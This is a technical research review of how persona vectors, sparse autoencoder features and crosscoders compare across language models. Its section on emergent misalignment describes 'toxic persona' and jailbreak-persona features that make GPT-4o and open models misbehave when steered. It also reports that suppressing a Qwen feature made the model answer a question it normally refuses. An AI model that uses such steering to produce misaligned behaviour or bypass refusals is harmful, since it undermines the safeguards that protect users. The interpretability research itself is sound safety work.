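The result from the word tests may not carry over to persona vectors. A word direction is the direction that raises a score most steeply, so it follows the transfer rule for probes, whereas a persona vector is a difference between activations and follows the rule for steering vectors. The two rules agree only if the true relation between the models is close to a rotation, possibly with a change of scale. That seems to hold for these word directions, but the word tests cannot establish that it holds for the directions that separate personas.

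### Character traits across families

The evidence on character traits is much more limited. Bello and colleagues tested openness and narcissism, and Lee and colleagues tested sycophancy, but both only tested transfer between models of different sizes in the same family. The cross-family tests by Sadeghi and Becker and by Murphy and Brostow did not include character traits.

Huang and colleagues transferred sycophancy vectors between Llama and Qwen, but the vectors had little effect even in their own models, where they raised the probability of the sycophantic answer by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. Qwen2's vector, transferred with a map fitted on another concept's texts, raised it by 4.2 points in Llama 2, which is 4.7 times the effect of Llama 2's own vector. That ratio is large mostly because Llama 2's own vector had so little effect.

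Their best cross-family evidence on a trait that Anthropic also studied is for the tendency to make up facts. Llama 3.1's own vector did not increase the probability of made-up answers, so only transfers into Llama 2 and Qwen2 are informative. With maps fitted on another concept's texts, the plain ratios were:

| Source → target | Two-choice questions | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Llama 2 | 1.01 | −0.11 |
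| Llama 2 → Qwen2 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 → Qwen2 | −0.15 | 0.51 |

Which transfers worked depends on the measure. In Llama 2, Qwen2's vector worked as well as Llama 2's own on two-choice questions but had no useful effect on written answers. Llama 3.1's vector showed the opposite pattern in Qwen2. Each score comes from only 50 questions, and there is no random vector with a matched side effect for comparison, so the results are compatible with anything from substantial transfer to very little.

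## Matching dictionary features across models

A steering test uses a persona vector as a whole, so it cannot show which parts of the vector two models share. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) separate the parts by expressing each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can then look for the same features in another model's dictionary.

### From activations to features

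For an activation h, the SAE's encoder computes a strength zᵢ for every feature i. The decoder then adds up the features' directions dᵢ in those amounts:

z = ReLU(W h + b) and h ≈ Σ zᵢ dᵢ + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most of the strengths at zero, either by penalising their total (an L1 penalty) or by keeping only the k largest (TopK). Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, or use another language model to label it from those texts.

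Because the decoder is a plain sum, a persona vector splits into features too. Averaging the formula over the responses with the trait and over those without it, then subtracting, gives

v ≈ Σ (z̄ᵢ⁺ − z̄ᵢ⁻) dᵢ

Suppose a flattery feature averages a strength of 3 in sycophantic responses and 1 in the others, a hedging feature averages 1 in sycophantic responses and 2 in the others, and a feature for the word "you" averages 2 in both. The sycophancy vector is then 2 times the flattery direction minus 1 times the hedging direction. Putting this vector through the encoder would miss the drop in hedging, because the encoder cannot output negative strengths.

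A quicker way to describe v is to list the features whose directions have the highest cosine with it. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared three of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's persona vectors with a dictionary of 131,072 features. The highest cosine was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for making up facts. The highest cosine among 131,072 random directions would be only about 0.07, so the dictionary contains features related to these traits. But a vector made of seven equal, perpendicular parts would also have a cosine of 0.38 with each part. Matching only the closest sycophancy feature across two models would therefore leave most of the persona vector uncompared.

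### Pairing features by when they are active

Features have no natural order, and the directions of two unrelated models are in different coordinates. What researchers can compare is when the features are active. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used this to pair features before comparing their geometry:

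1. Run both models on the same text and record the strength of every feature at every token.
2. For each feature in model A, find the feature in model B whose strengths correlate best with its own.
3. Discard poor pairs. Lan and colleagues dropped features that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no word in common among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several features had the same partner.
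4. Put the decoder directions of the remaining pairs in the same order and compare the two sets with SVCCA and RSA.
5. Pair the features at random many times and repeat step 4, to see what scores arise by chance.

This is not circular, because step 2 uses only the features' activity and step 4 only their directions.

Lan and colleagues measured an SVCCA score of 0.70 between matched features from layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, against 0.009 for random pairings. The RSA score was only 0.195, against 0.0004 for random pairings. Invertible linear transformations don't affect SVCCA, so a linear map seems to relate the two sets of feature directions well even though the distances within each set agree only weakly. Groups of features with related meanings also matched. For 24 emotion features in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, SVCCA was 0.83, against 0.15 for shuffled pairs.

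These scores describe only the pairs kept after step 3, typically about 20% of all pairs. Between Llama 3 8B Instruct and the Llama 3.1 8B base model, only 7% were kept, and those pairs had an SVCCA of 0.3. The Gemma comparison used just 22,500 tokens, so a feature active on one token in a thousand would appear about 22 times. Lan and colleagues compared only models with the same tokeniser because step 2 matches activity token by token.

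Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, asked whether features match when the architecture changes. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. The two models share a tokeniser and a training set. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on every layer of both and recorded each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any Mamba feature over a million tokens. They then repeated the search in two easier settings:

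| Where they looked for Pythia's features | Mean highest correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model trained from another random seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Picking the best match from hundreds of thousands of candidates inflates all three numbers, so the differences between them are more informative than their absolute values. Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. However, the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a suffix or a digit. Features for more complex patterns usually correlated at 0.3 to 0.8. Persona features are probably complex, so the average may overstate how well they match.

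### Two dictionaries for the same model

The first row of the table shows that retraining an SAE on the same language model is enough to change its features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed and paired the features one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. The features can be compared this way because both SAEs use the same model's coordinates. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

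| Model | Features in each dictionary | Features found again with a new seed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% | Paulo and Belrose |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | About 75% | Gerasimov and colleagues |

The GPT-2 figure comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), who trained 96 SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and required only the decoder vectors to match. Dictionary size probably matters too, since Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features. They also found that SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones.

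This instability sets a noise ceiling for any comparison between models using separately trained dictionaries. SAEs trained from different seeds on two exact copies of Pythia-160M would share only about 42% of their features. The ceiling and the comparison have to use the same measure, and decoder cosines cannot be that measure if the models are unrelated. Wang and colleagues' Mamba study uses correlations for both and finds 0.74, which is 91% of the 0.81 ceiling.

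Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from the same seed can make their features match more closely. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed. Matches between neighbouring layers in that collection may therefore partly reflect the shared seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the ceiling is less severe than it looks. Most features reappeared in either nearly all the dictionaries or almost none. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable features.

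The unstable features also spanned much the same region of activation space in every dictionary. In a three-dimensional example, one dictionary could contain the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so no feature counts as shared at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets can represent every vector in the space exactly. Two models could have the same persona vector while their dictionaries split it into different features, so comparing the subspaces that groups of features span is safer than counting matched pairs.

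### One dictionary for several models

Training a single dictionary on all the models avoids the seed problem. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) did this for the roughly one-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. The four models' tokenisers differ, so the paper split each text into the shortest stretches whose boundaries all four share, and used the activations at the last token of each stretch.

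Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all the models share one list of features. Training keeps each feature's meaning the same across models in two ways. For each stretch of text, all the models must use the same 128 active features, chosen half the time by the models jointly and half the time by one model picked at random. Each model's feature strengths must also reconstruct the other models' activations.

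The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in activations on average when each model later chose its features alone, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained separately on each model. On average, 59 of the 128 features were the same in all four models. Their strengths correlated 1.8 times as highly between models as the strengths of separately trained features that Ognev and colleagues matched after training.

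Part of this agreement comes from the training, which directly rewards it. The result therefore shows that each model's activations contain the information needed to compute the same features, but not that SAEs trained on each model alone would have found them. Ognev and colleagues tested less directly whether a feature plays the same role in each model. They scored each feature on how well it reflects the input and on how it affects the output. Between models, these scores correlated at only 0.52 and 0.48, so features that are active on the same text can still have different effects.

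They also added new models while keeping the dictionary fixed. The dictionary fitted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as well as the model's own SAE did, though the dictionary had been trained partly on the model's base version. It fitted Hunyuan-1.8B, from a different developer, equally well. Evidence on chat models, the usual source of persona vectors, is otherwise lacking.

### Crosscoders

A shared dictionary that rewards agreement is a poor tool for finding differences. A crosscoder, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, computes one strength fⱼ for each feature from both models' activations together, but has a separate output direction for each model:

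h_A ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼᴬ + b_A and h_B ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼᴮ + b_B

The relative decoder norm compares the lengths of a feature's two directions:

Rⱼ = ‖dⱼᴬ‖ / (‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models use the feature, while 1 suggests that only A does and 0 that only B does.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways a shared feature can end up with R = 1. Both come from the L1 penalty, which penalizes each feature in proportion to its strength times the sum of its two lengths.

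In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a feature from the model that uses it more weakly. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and adds 3 to the chat model's activation and 1 to the base model's. For a direction of length x, let the cost be the squared error plus 2x:

- In the chat model, the cost is (3 − x)² + 2x, which is lowest at x = 2.
- In the base model, the cost is (1 − x)² + 2x = 1 + x², which is lowest at x = 0.

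R is then 2/(2 + 0) = 1, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model. Without the penalty, the lengths would be 3 and 1, and R would be 0.75.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two. Suppose a concept has strength 5 and a direction of length 1 in each model:

| Solution | Lengths in chat and base | L1 penalty | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | (1, 1) | 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 | 1 |
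| Two separate features | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 5 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 10 | 2 |

The two solutions reconstruct the activations equally well and have the same penalty, so training does not favor the first. The second makes each model appear to have a feature that the other lacks.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues find the multiple of a supposedly chat-only feature that best explains the base model's activations, then divide it by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to chat, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Running the test on the crosscoder's reconstruction detects decoupling, and running it on what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct detects shrinkage. In Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, most of the 3,176 features that an L1 crosscoder had marked as chat-only failed these tests.

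BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising their lengths, largely solved both problems. This limit favours the first row of the table, which uses one active feature instead of two. One of the chat-only features it found was for questions about the model's own experiences. Its strength was 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?"

But BatchTopK is biased toward shared features. It favors a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, over an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in a single model. Standard crosscoders can therefore also make two models look more alike than they are.

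### Differences between unrelated models

Jiralerspong and Bricken countered this bias with Dedicated Feature Crosscoders, which reserve part of the dictionary for each model. Features in A's part can help reconstruct only A, so their length in B is exactly zero. They trained these crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations for two pairs of chat models, making 5% of the features exclusive.

In a comparison of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and Llama had one for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Qwen feature produced propaganda, and weakening it made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses. In a second comparison, GPT-OSS-20B had one feature for identifying itself as ChatGPT and another for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, while DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B had its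 own party-alignment feature. DeepSeek built this model on a Qwen3-8B base, which weakens the replication of the party-alignment finding.

Jiralerspong and Bricken checked the features in three ways:

- They mapped each feature's direction into the other model with a separately fitted affine map and steered both models. A judge compared the effects, and all the features above received the highest exclusivity score.
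- They steered with the main political features on 30 prompts each. The features strongly changed the model they came from and had almost no effect on the other.
- They retrained the Llama–Qwen crosscoder with two more seeds. The party-alignment feature appeared all three times, but the American one only twice.

The first two checks also depend on how well directions transfer. A feature would look exclusive if the map handled it badly, as the stitching study's map between Gemma models did with Greek. Most features in the exclusive parts did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend the method for finding candidates to test. They also note that the other model may still have the concept that an exclusive feature represents.

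The dictionary's shared features can be used to transfer persona vectors between models. To transfer Llama's sycophancy vector to Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken found the shared features whose directions in Llama were closest to the vector. They then averaged those features' directions in Qwen, weighting each by the cosine similarity between its Llama direction and the original vector. Steering Qwen with the result produced responses much like those of the steered Llama. This is a rare example of a character trait transferring between model families, but comparing responses side by side does not measure transfer retention.

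### Persona features in emergent misalignment

The best-known persona features come from OpenAI. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its pretraining. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice or insecure code and looked for the features behind its broad misbehaviour:

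1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000.
3. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of responses incoherent.

The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters in pretraining text and on role-play jailbreaks in chats. Adding it made GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its strength separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its strength also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the misalignment score had not yet changed. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm.

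All of this evidence comes from GPT-4o and its own fine-tunes, which share a starting point. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for similar features in four open models. These features caused the most misalignment in each:

| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned responses when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |
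| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% |

Vetter and colleagues describe the Gemma 3 feature as similar to OpenAI's toxic persona. It responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant, and steering with it produces an assistant that describes itself as harmful. Part of the resemblance comes from the search, because they chose candidates whose descriptions mentioned jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm and other themes from earlier work. The effect on behaviour is better evidence, because in the three models where they also tested random features, the chosen features caused misalignment in 2% to 5% of responses on average, while random features from the same rankings caused it in at most 0.2%.

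None of these studies has matched a misaligned persona feature with one in an unrelated model by correlating their activity on the same text. The evidence for a common toxic persona is that the features have similar descriptions and similar steering effects, but two features could share both and still be represented differently.

The Gemma 3 feature could be matched with features in Llama or Qwen now, since the models and their SAEs are public, but GPT-4o's activations are available only inside OpenAI. Lan and colleagues' filter would need changing first, because it keeps only pairs that share a top token, and Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that many of their features activate on tokens with no obvious connection to the concept. Averaging each feature's activation over whole passages before correlating would suit personas better. The baseline for that correlation would be the correlation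 between the Gemma 3 feature and its closest match in a retrained Gemma 3 dictionary.

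## Telling similar behaviour from similar representation

A steering test uses behaviour as evidence about a model's internals. That evidence can mislead, because two models can behave similarly or represent a trait similarly without doing both.

Nielsen and Marconato (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence between two models' output probabilities does not guarantee similar representations. One reason is that the divergence weights each token by its probability, so even large differences on unlikely tokens can have little effect on it. If a token has a probability of one in a million in model A and one in a billion in model B, it adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence. But its score relative to the likely tokens differs by about 6.9 between the models, so they must have different final activations or output weights.

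In the opposite case, models behave differently but have similar representations. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares how small models arrange 21 emotions. Qwen 2.5 1.5B yields easily on its stated beliefs but follows procedures inconsistently, and Llama 3.2 3B does the reverse. Their tables of emotion similarities still had a rank correlation of 0.81. The example is imperfect because the behaviour concerns compliance while the representation concerns emotions, and the two models may well represent compliance differently.

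| | Similar representation | Different representation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar behaviour | A model and a copy with a rotated residual stream | Models with nearly equal output probabilities but unlike activations |
| Different behaviour | Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, as far as emotions go | Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on Chinese politics, where the crosscoder found a party-alignment feature only in Qwen |

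Scoring two models' responses is enough to tell whether they behave similarly. Telling whether they represent a persona similarly requires an internal comparison, such as representational similarity analysis (RSA) on trait vectors, or steering one model with a vector transferred from the other through a map fitted on neutral text. A transferred probe is weaker evidence, since probes can transfer well where steering vectors do not.

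Internal comparisons can also mismeasure similarity. They can understate it by including components that later layers ignore, or overstate it because the text is similar.

### Components that later layers ignore

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot identify a unique steering vector. For a small push, adding αv to an activation changes the output scores by αJv. Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the rate at which each score changes with each coordinate of the activation. If later layers ignore a direction n, then Jn = 0, and for any number β

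J(v + βn) = Jv + βJn = Jv

If later layers do not use the direction n, the vectors v and v + βn steer the model identically. For example, if later layers use only the first two of three coordinates, (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −3) have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is −0.45.

In models with LayerNorm, J sends one direction exactly to zero, because LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates, which cancels any number added to all of them. Llama and Qwen do not subtract the average. J also has far more rows than columns, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, so its shape does not force it to send any direction to zero. In practice, the important quantity is the number of directions whose effect is too small to notice.

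Venkatesh and Kurapath extracted two vectors for each of five traits, including politeness and agreeableness, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One was the usual difference of means over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, and the other was the first principal component of the activations on the same prompts. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. Yet when they steered the models with each vector and scored the generated text with trait classifiers, the average scores differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations.

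### Problems with the evidence

The negative cosines mean less than they seem to, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and the opposite vector is equally valid. *Persona Dosing* (2026) solves this by choosing the sign that agrees with the difference of means, and also gives the two vectors the same length. Venkatesh and Kurapath mention neither step. Without a rule for the sign, −0.54 could just as well have been +0.54, so only the sizes of the cosines, from 0.08 to 0.54, are informative.

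It is also unclear how much the vectors changed the text. A principal component with the wrong sign should lower a trait that the difference of means raises, so near-equal effects would suggest that neither vector did much. Two vectors that do nothing have equal effects whatever their directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot the classifier scores at several steering strengths but give no effect sizes relative to unsteered text.

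Another of their tests added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the difference of means. The trait scores changed by only 0.12 standard deviations on average in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But they do not report the length of the difference of means. The addition would turn a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees but a vector of length 10 by less than 6 degrees, in which case we would expect almost no change in the scores.

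In a further test, they matched the lengths and measured next-token scores instead of traits. The perpendicular vector p changed the scores by 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector v had, so it clearly affected later layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath still see evidence of equivalence, because replacing v with a random vector r of the same length changed the scores even more. Simple geometry predicts this, because going from v to v + p is a step of length |v|, while going from v to r is a step of about √2·|v|. If later layers responded equally to all directions, the ratio of the first change to the second would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. In Qwen it was 0.67 to 0.73. In Llama it was 0.47 to 0.68, mostly because v had a larger effect than a perpendicular vector of the same length, which suggests that v is not interchangeable with other vectors.

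Their estimate of the null space has a similar problem. They count a direction as ignored if activations hardly varied along it across 200 prompts, and they report that about 94% of Llama's directions qualify (their own formula gives more than 98%). But 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so this method would class at least 95% of directions as ignored in any model with 4,096 dimensions. Random perpendicular vectors lie mostly within this supposed null space, yet they changed the output substantially.

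The algebra is correct, but the experiments do not show how much freedom it leaves in real models. There is better evidence that dissimilar vectors can have the same effect. The earliest persona vectors from OLMo-3 steered the finished assistant despite a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared sycophancy vectors that different methods had learned for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Methods that trained vectors for all layers at once produced vectors with low cosine similarities, even at layers where the steered activations closely matched those produced by a prompt. Because these vectors act together across layers, no single one has to capture the whole trait. Methods that steered only one layer produced vectors that were more similar to one another.

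A different vector does not always reproduce the same behaviour. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. When they trained two new vectors that had to be perpendicular to the original, neither matched its performance.

### Comparing effects instead of vectors

Comparing two steering vectors by their effects on later activations removes any component that later layers don't use. The researcher runs the same texts with and without each vector, averages the change in activations at a later layer, and takes the cosine between the two average changes.

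Sinii and colleagues trained a separate steering vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Vectors at many layers raised accuracy by similar amounts, so a benchmark score alone would not have revealed that the last layer's vector worked differently. At the end of the network, the changes caused by the other vectors had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another, but the change caused by the last layer's vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others. That vector worked mostly by making the model begin its answer with "To". Adding this word to the prompt, without any steering, produced about three quarters of the vector's gain in accuracy.

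For small pushes, there is also a formula. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, show that adding a vector u changes the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of about

½ uᵀGu, with G = JᵀHJ

In their notation, J gives the effect on the final activation instead of on the output scores. H measures how strongly changes in the final activation affect the probabilities. They use G to find steering directions with few side effects, but it also gives a cosine that ignores inert components:

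cos_G(v, w) = vᵀGw / √(vᵀGv × wᵀGw)

In the three-coordinate example, the third row and column of G are all zeros, so the two vectors have a cosine of 1 instead of −0.45. G depends on the text, so the products need averaging over many texts.

Two models have no common G, but if they share a vocabulary, each vector's effect on the token scores is a list with one number per token. Researchers can compare the two lists directly, without fitting a map between the models, even if the models have different widths. They should first subtract each list's average, because raising every score equally doesn't change the probabilities. If the tokenisers differ, they can keep only the words that are single tokens in both.

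The same idea could improve RSA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that task-irrelevant activity can dominate RSA and linear CKA, making networks that do the same thing look arbitrarily different. Using cos_G instead of the ordinary cosine between traits within each model would reduce this problem.

The disadvantage of comparing models at the output is that this is close to comparing their behaviour. Two models might raise the scores of the same flattering words through different internal steps. Measuring the effects at several depths helps, but doing so at intermediate layers again requires an activation map.

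### When similar text makes models look alike

Most persona vectors average a model's activations over its own responses, so they encode what the model wrote as well as the trait. Polite responses contain more thanks and apologies than rude ones, and any model that processes text has to represent those words. If two models write similar polite and rude responses, their vectors will share this content even if the models represent the trait itself differently. Filtering out responses that do not clearly show the trait probably makes the texts even more alike. The correlations above 0.92 between role loadings in *The Assistant Axis* come from vectors of this kind.

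RSA and CKA can give two untrained networks with random weights a high similarity score merely because they received the same inputs. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that similar inputs tend to have similar activations in the first layers of any network.

How much models agree also depends on which texts the comparison uses. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models using a version of RSA that gives more weight to nearby texts. On web text, the score was about 0.53 with ordinary RSA and about 0.10 when they kept only pairs of close neighbours, with each neighbourhood covering 0.5% of the texts. Part of the drop is expected, because distances between neighbours vary less, so noise matters more. But a list of roles that mixes "pirate" with "consultant"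 mainly tests coarse distinctions, which almost any model would pick up from the wording of the responses. Models that agree on such a list may still disagree on whether "calm" is closer to "patient" or to "methodical".

### Feeding both models the same text

Giving both models identical text prevents differences in their writing from affecting the comparison. Jeong gave twelve models the same short passages about each emotion. Across five model families, the tables of emotion similarities had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92. But the vectors can still reflect the text itself. Angry passages contain different words from calm ones, and because both models read exactly the same words, they can look even more alike.

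A stricter control also keeps the text identical across the two conditions, as Nadaf did with the reckless and cautious speakers. The model wrote each response under a neutral system prompt, then read it under each speaker's description, so the difference in activations reflects who the model was told is speaking. To compare two models, researchers could have both read the same set of these responses.

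The system prompts still differ in wording, and attention can carry information about words such as "reckless" into the response's activations. Nadaf therefore built subspaces in the same way for contrasts in style and topic. Persona subspaces from different domains overlapped with each other by 0.513. The persona subspace shared across domains overlapped much less with the style subspace (0.182) and the topic subspace (0.097), so style explains some of the persona subspace but not most of it.

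Vectors extracted while a model reads may also differ from those that matter when it writes. Jeong found that emotion vectors from reading and writing agreed poorly in Mistral 7B (a correlation of 0.09) and only somewhat better in Llama 3.1 8B (0.36). But changing details of the writing method alone lowered the correlation to 0.02 or 0.03, so unreliable measurement may explain much of the disagreement. A comparison that uses reading still needs a steering test to show that the vectors affect what the model writes.

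Text written by a single model may have its own peculiarities. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) extracted emotion vectors from Gemma using passages written by Claude, then searched 47,274 other documents and checked each vector on the ones that activated it most. Emotions whose vectors had a high cosine similarity also tended to be active together in those documents, with a correlation of about 0.9. This is reassuring, but the agreement is partly automatic, because if activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between their projections onto two vectors would equal the cosine between the vectors for any text.

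### A text encoder as a baseline

The second control measures how much agreement the text alone can produce. It uses a text encoder unrelated to either model, such as a network that converts documents into vectors for a search engine:

1. Run the responses used for the persona vectors through the encoder.
2. For each trait, subtract the encoder's mean vector without the trait from its mean with the trait.
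3. Compute the cosines between all these trait vectors.
4. Correlate the encoder's table of cosines with the table from each language model.

If both models read the same text, a partial correlation then shows how much they agree beyond what the encoder predicts:

r_partial = (r_AB − r_AE·r_BE) / √((1 − r_AE²)(1 − r_BE²))

Here r_AB is the correlation between the two models' tables, and r_AE and r_BE are their correlations with the encoder's table. Suppose both models correlate with the encoder at 0.85. The partial correlation is 0.64 if they correlate with each other at 0.90, but only 0.10 if they correlate at 0.75, which is still a high raw correlation. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* proposes a similar correction, using regression to remove the effect of similarity among the inputs.

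When each model wrote its own responses, the encoder needs to process the two sets separately. The correlation between the two resulting tables then measures how similar the models' writing is.

This baseline can remove too much. A good encoder also distinguishes polite text from rude text, so some of what it predicts is real similarity in how the models represent traits. A low partial correlation therefore shows only that the text remains a possible explanation, not that the models represent the traits differently. No persona study seems to have run this baseline.

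### Fifty-three traits in two models

Models can also be similar in which traits steering can change. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, classified 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. They extracted each model's own vectors, steered with them at several layers and strengths, and had a judge score each trait from 0 to 100. A trait is "natural" if it scores at least 70 without steering and steering adds little. It is "steerable" if it starts below 70 and rises by at least 10 points at full strength. It is "intractable" if it starts below 70 and steering barely raises it, or if extraction fails.

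| Domain | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable | Mean gain, Qwen / gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17 traits) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 / 11.6 |
| Generic (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 21.4 / 11.3 |
| Elementary teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 8.1 / 3.7 |
| Agentic (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 / 2.4 |

The same six clinician traits, including empathy and trustworthiness, were natural in both models, and the models differed only in which clinician trait was intractable. All nine agentic traits, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both. The models differed much more on the generic traits, which include sycophancy, humour and the Big Five. One generic trait has no label for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the positive examples.

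The close agreement is still behavioural evidence, because each label depends only on how a judge scored the model's responses. The procedure never compares the two models' vectors. Unrelated directions could raise sycophancy by 30 points in each model, and both would get the same label. For the agentic traits, the label shows little more than that both models already act as competent assistants, which developers train them to do.

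The divergence on generic traits is also weak evidence that the models represent those traits differently. Zeng and colleagues multiplied each vector by the same numbers in both models, which does not ensure equally strong steering. The mean gain was smaller in gpt-oss-20b in every domain, including the clinician traits, so its steering may have been weaker. Changing the 10-point threshold to 5 or 15 moved up to ten traits per model into another category. Zeng and colleagues also used gpt-oss-20b as the judge and did not test random vectors for comparison.

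A model may still have a direction for a trait even if the trait is labelled intractable for that model. The original gpt-oss-20b refused to act out one trait, but a vector for that trait from a fine-tuned variant worked in the original model.

Researchers could use the same vectors to compare the models' internal representations. They could compute the cosines between trait vectors within each model, then correlate the two tables of cosines to test whether the models arrange the traits alike. They would have to leave out the trait that gpt-oss-20b refused to act out, since that model has no vector for it, but the remaining traits are plenty for a relabelling test.

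### Predicting one model's persona effects from another's

One model's outputs alone can reveal a good deal about how another model will respond to personas. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this without using activations in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* They asked models to answer two-choice questions as a particular kind of person and changed one of 57 attributes at a time, such as tolerance for risk. They measured the persona effect, which is the resulting change in the log odds of answer A over answer B, in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model and a trained version.

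They scored predictions ŷ of the true effects y on new questions:

Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²

Predicting one model's persona effects directly from another's gave a median Q² of 0.47, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is the score for predicting that personas have no effect. Multiplying the effects in the target model's own base model by a single number gave better predictions, with a Q² of 0.62 to 0.79. Different models therefore respond to personas in partly similar ways, but this could happen whether or not they share any internal directions.

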